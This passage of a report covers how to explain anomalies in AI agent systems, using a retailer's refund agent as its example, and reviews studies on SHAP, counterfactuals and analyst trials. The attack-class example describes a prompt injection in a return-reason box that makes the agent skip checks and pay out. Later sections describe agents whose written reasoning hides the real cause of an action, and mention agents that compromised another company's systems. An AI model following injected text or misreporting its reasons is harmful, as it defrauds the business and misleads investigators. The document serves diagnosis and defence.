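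However, the result depends on the reference. During the kettle recall, 600 customers received 600 refunds. If the analyst uses that afternoon as the reference, refunds contribute nothing and customers contribute 128. Both results are correct, since Tuesday had too many refunds for an ordinary afternoon and too few customers for a recall. The analyst can't conclude from either that the payments service was to blame. With the recall as the reference, the recall would score zero, and so would an afternoon on which 600 dishonest customers each obtained one refund.

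Correlated features can distort SHAP's results, as *Mitigating Explanation Leakage in Financial Fraud Detection Systems* (2026) notes. *When Does Shapley-Guided Ensembling Help?* (2026) found that SHAP's reliability in fraud detection depended strongly on the type of model. Denzel, Stadelmann and colleagues, in *Intrinsic and Post-Hoc Explainability for Anomaly Detection in Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, recommend using more than one explanation method. Their detector's internal weights showed when an attack occurred, while SHAP identified the features involved.

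Attribution can also help explain unexpected business events. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (Mougan Navarro, 2025) compares the attributions for new data with those for the training data. A difference suggests that a change in the inputs has affected how the model reaches its predictions, and the operator can see this before the true outcomes are known.

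### Counterfactuals, traces and rules

A counterfactual explanation describes what would have to be different for the outcome to change. It can describe a change in the detector's input or a change in the world, and the two can give different results. If an analyst changes only Tuesday's confirmation time to normal in the detector's input, the score falls from 164 to 128, which is still high enough to trigger the alarm. If the payments service had been prompt, the agent would not have retried, there would have been 200 refunds, and the alarm would not have gone off. Only the second counterfactual is about the cause, and testing it requires a repair or a replay.

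A path through a trace lists what the agent read and did, in order, from the first input to the harm. But only rerunning the agent with a step corrected can show which step caused the harm. Most existing tools use traces to help developers find failures. *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces* (2026) instead proposes using them to explain an agent's decisions to users and auditors.

For a policy violation, the most direct explanation cites the breached rule: "Refunds above £100 need approval. Payment 7719 was for £140, and the approvals system contains no approval for it." If the records are complete, this proves a breach but does not show why anyone broke the rule.

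Readable rules can also replace a complex detector. *Combining Supervised and Unsupervised Learning for Efficient, Explainable, and Interoperable Anomaly Detection* (Weintraub, Rise and colleagues) trains a decision tree to imitate an existing detector, then turns the tree into simple conditions on the data. The match was imperfect, with an average F1 score of about 77%. The rules themselves make the decision in this system, so the rule a user sees is the real reason for the alarm. A company that kept the original detector and used the rules only to explain its alarms would sometimes give the wrong reason.

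### What each class needs

An explanation of the cause must contain different things for each class of anomaly. The examples below use the four stories about the retailer's Tuesday, with invented details.

| Class | Essential parts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Attack | Entry point, path and extent | Hostile text first arrived in the "reason for return" box at 12:40. The agent read it, skipped the returns check and paid. The same text came from 312 accounts, which received £12,480. |
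| System fault | A cause that engineers can reproduce | If a confirmation takes more than five seconds, the agent pays again, up to twice. This happened in 20 of 20 test runs with a slow payments service and in none of 20 with a fast one. |
| Policy violation | The rule, the evidence and any exemption | The returns policy sets a 30-day limit. The edit history shows that a supervisor removed it at 13:05. The operations director, who can waive the limit, had not done so. |
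| Unexpected business event | The outside cause and how long it will last | A manufacturer recalled a kettle at 9:00. Of the 400 extra refunds, 390 are for that model. The product-safety manager expects most claims within three weeks. |

The extent of an attack is usually the hardest part to establish. An investigator who stops at the first fraudulent refund may miss a false note that the attacker planted in the agent's memory, so the explanation should list which systems and dates the investigator searched. If a fault is hard to reproduce, as Anthropic's compiler bug was, the engineer should record how often it occurs and under what conditions. The explanation of a business event should include its expected duration, which determines whether the retailer needs a temporary threshold or a new normal range.

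If the class is still uncertain, the explanation should name the remaining possibilities and the evidence that would separate them.

What to include also depends on the reader. A security analyst needs the hostile text and the accounts that sent it. An engineer needs software versions and steps to reproduce the fault, and a compliance officer needs the wording of the rule and the approval records. A manager mainly needs to know the cost, the likely duration and what decision to make.

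The person affected needs to know what happened to their money or data and how to object. In *The explanation dialogues* (2025), experts considered what explanations under the GDPR should look like. Several found SHAP plots confusing or possibly misleading, although one view was that customers could use a plot to contest a decision without understanding it. For a refused refund, a plain message would probably work better: "Our records show that you returned the kettle on day 45, and the limit is 30 days. If you returned it earlier, please send us the receipt."

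A company can also produce different explanations at different times. For payment fraud, *Extended Empirical Validation of the Explainability Solution Space* (2026) recommends calculating SHAP values for every transaction, as a record for auditors. It recommends generating counterfactuals only for blocked payments that a customer disputes or an analyst reviews, an estimated 2% to 5% of blocked payments.

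### Do explanations help people judge alarms?

The largest of the recent studies, *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025), tested Microsoft's own product with 167 security analysts, who each judged 25 emails that employees had reported as suspicious. One group worked without the AI agent. For a second group, the emails that the agent had classified as malicious came first, but the analysts didn't know that an agent had sorted them. A third group had the same order and also saw the agent's verdicts and brief reasons.

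Bono estimated that analysts with the agent would find up to 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute if they reviewed only the emails it flagged. About 83% of this gain came from having fewer emails to review and 17% from the agent's verdicts and reasons.

Bono also inserted some wrong verdicts. When the agent called a malicious email harmless and gave a plausible reason, analysts with the agent missed the email 46% of the time, compared with 17% for those without it. When the agent wrongly called a harmless email malicious, the two groups made similar numbers of mistakes. The trial shows that skilled readers often fail to notice a wrong verdict when a plausible explanation supports it. Because the verdict and the explanation always appeared together, it is unclear which of them misled people.

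A better explanation may not lead to better judgements. In *Code-Grounded Agentic Explanations for Static Analysis Vulnerability Findings*, Johnson, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2026) asked 24 people, including ten software developers, to judge warnings about security flaws in a web application. Each participant used two explanation tools. The older one sent a single prompt to a language model, while the newer one had to consult the program's code and the rule behind the warning.

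Participants judged 53% of warnings correctly with the newer tool and 46% with the older one, a difference that could easily be chance (p = .59). Speed did not differ significantly, and trust barely changed. The share of proposed repairs that were correct rose from 19% to 41%, but this was also not significant (p = .069). Participants found the newer tool significantly easier to use. They completed only 124 of 240 possible judgements, so the study could have missed a real improvement in accuracy.

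In an earlier study by the same team, 20 participants rated a language model's explanations higher than a standard tool's messages, but they did not judge warnings significantly more accurately when they had the explanations.

*Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (Rajhans, 2026) found larger differences between styles of explanation. Twelve security analysts and twelve graduate students sorted simulated alerts into real threats, harmless anomalies and false positives, with four alerts for each style.

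| Explanation style | Correct decisions | Time per alert | Reported workload (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence score | 65% | 18.4 s | 37.5 |
| Written reasons | 71% | 16.7 s | 42.1 |
| Counterfactual | 78% | 21.2 s | 58.3 |
| Confidence score with optional reasons | 82% | 19.1 s | 49.6 |

The last two styles did not differ significantly in accuracy. Participants read written reasons quickly, but novices sometimes accepted them uncritically. Every participant had an explanation, so the study cannot show that any style is better than none. *The Role of Explanation Styles and Perceived Accuracy on Decision Making* (2025) also found that counterfactuals improved people's performance in tasks based on predictions about business processes.

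An explanation sometimes helps more when it shows fewer features. *ContextBuddy* (Singh, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2025) tested SHAP explanations of network alerts on 13 people, 12 of whom had never used an intrusion detection system. When participants saw every feature, they classified 65.4% of alerts correctly and took 187 seconds per alert. When an AI assistant selected the relevant features, they classified 86.5% correctly in 142 seconds. When they could switch between the two views, accuracy fell back to 65.4%, though this condition always came last and they may have been tired.

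Layout may matter as well. In *From Watching to Steering* (2026), 20 people answered questions about coding agents' traces. The paper reports that a visual version of the trace helped people understand it and find errors better than the agent's ordinary logs did.

Ratings of helpfulness cannot replace such tests. In *Explainable Visual Anomaly Detection via Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025), 32 people rated two systems' explanations of defects in product images. They found the explanations at least partly helpful in 84.2% and 81.7% of cases, but the first system's explanations were misleading 3.1% of the time and the second's at least 11.7%.

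### Plausible but wrong accounts

A language model can write a fluent explanation of an event without having found its cause. *Stalled, Biased, and Confused* (Riddell, Riddell and colleagues, 2026) reports 48,000 simulated diagnoses of cloud failures by six openly available models. At best, the models' first guess named the right component 36% of the time on one dataset and 11% on a harder one. The study then used GPT-5 to look for 16 kinds of reasoning failure. The most common group included invented evidence, too little evidence, events in the wrong order and false causal links. The six models are well behind the best of late 2026, so the error rates are out of date, but a reviewer can still check explanations against the list of failures.

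A wrong explanation can also score well in automatic tests. In an example from *CloudIR-Bench* (2026), users could not upload files because of a configuration change in a system that distributes internet traffic. A model correctly wrote that uploads had failed but blamed a generic "backend service, API, or database" problem. Its answer still received a high score because the scoring method rewarded words shared with the correct answer. An engineer who followed the model's answer would have looked in the wrong place.

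When an agent explains its own behaviour, its written reasoning may be unfaithful, meaning that it does not reflect the computation that produced the action. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) describes three ways this can happen. The model may choose an answer first and justify it afterwards. It may need to produce the text to reach its answer, even though the words do not reflect the calculation. Or it may hide information in its choice of words.

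Researchers can test whether a model's written reasoning omits something that influenced its answer by adding a misleading cue to the question, such as attributing an answer to an authority. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes experiments in which such cues influenced models' answers but never appeared in their written reasoning. Similarly, an AI agent that handles refunds could pay because of a hostile sentence in a complaint, then write that it paid because of the customer's photo.

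Faithfulness varies widely between models. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) cites an evaluation by Young in which 12 open models scored from 39.7% to 89.9%. Newer models are not always easier to check. Davies and Bearman report that OpenAI found "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability" in GPT-6 Astra, so its written reasoning is less useful for detecting misbehaviour. Anthropic's evaluations still find unfaithful reasoning in its models, although its more powerful models do better. Davies and Bearman recommend using a set of tests because no single test detects all three kinds of unfaithfulness.

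An investigator can still use an agent's stated reason as a lead. If the agent names the photo, the investigator can rerun the case without the photo, and then without the hostile sentence, to see which removal changes the payment.

### Linking each claim to the evidence

The best way to guard against a plausible but wrong explanation is to divide it into separate claims and require evidence for each. For example, a language model might draft this explanation of a triple refund: "The payments service was overloaded and confirmed the payment late, so the agent paid three times."

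| Claim | Evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The confirmation was late | The payments log shows a request at 14:02:10 and its confirmation at 14:02:21 | Supported |
| The agent paid three times | The trace contains payment calls at 14:02:10, 14:02:15 and 14:02:20, and the bank made three payments | Supported |
| The delay caused the extra payments | With a fast payments service, the same request produces one payment | Supported by replay |
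| The payments service was overloaded | None | Remove, or label as a guess |

Each link between a claim and its evidence needs checking, because a model can cite a real log entry that does not support its claim. Software can confirm simple facts such as times and amounts, but a causal claim needs a replay or similar test. *AnomalyJev* (2026) uses a related method for explanations of defects in images. Expert raters mark whether an explanation gives the wrong verdict, defect type or location, or includes invented details, so errors are recorded even when other statements are correct.

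A system can also make its decisions in a form that people can check. In GURU, a system for engineering and other high-risk work (Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues, 2026), a reviewer examines the recorded steps and rule decisions, "not a language model's account of itself". This works for a rule such as the retailer's £100 limit, but is harder for a judgement such as whether a complaint is believable.

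Links to evidence may not increase readers' trust. In interviews after the experiment by Johnson and colleagues, participants said that links to the code helped them find and understand a problem, but many still based their trust on their own reading. That is reasonable, since links are meant to let readers check.

### Keeping evidence without exposing people or defences

The evidence an investigator needs often contains personal data. A complaint may include a customer's address or a description of an injury, and the same message may contain the hostile text of an attack. The GDPR requires organisations to collect no more personal data than they need and to keep it no longer than necessary. But Zhu and Pu's tests suggest that if the retailer deletes the content and keeps only times and error codes, it may never find the cause.

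A sensible compromise is to store customers' names separately from the trace, under a code that only a few investigators can reverse. Most engineers can diagnose a repeated payment without knowing who received it. The retailer could delete the full text after a fixed period and keep the sequence of tool calls for longer. Once someone opens an investigation, the retailer should suspend deletion of the relevant records.

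A very short retention period would be risky because some causes are discovered late. One early warning at OpenAI came 64 days before its agents began to compromise Hugging Face's systems. If OpenAI had deleted its logs after 30 days, investigators would have lost the record of that warning. The retailer should therefore base the period on how long its own past problems took to discover.

Explanations can also help attackers. A counterfactual such as "We would have paid if your account had been more than 30 days old" helps an honest customer understand why the agent refused, but a fraudster can learn from it to open accounts a month in advance. The retailer could give customers the facts about their own case and a way to reach a human reviewer, while sharing the exact thresholds only with its security staff. Withholding the thresholds makes a refusal harder to contest, so the reviewer needs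 access to the full explanation and the power to reverse the decision.

Other companies may need some of the same details to protect themselves. Turri suggests a reporting channel for AI like the one in aviation, where staff can report incidents anonymously. Once the retailer has fixed the vulnerability in its own system, it could share the hostile text and the path that text took through the agent, with customers' details removed.
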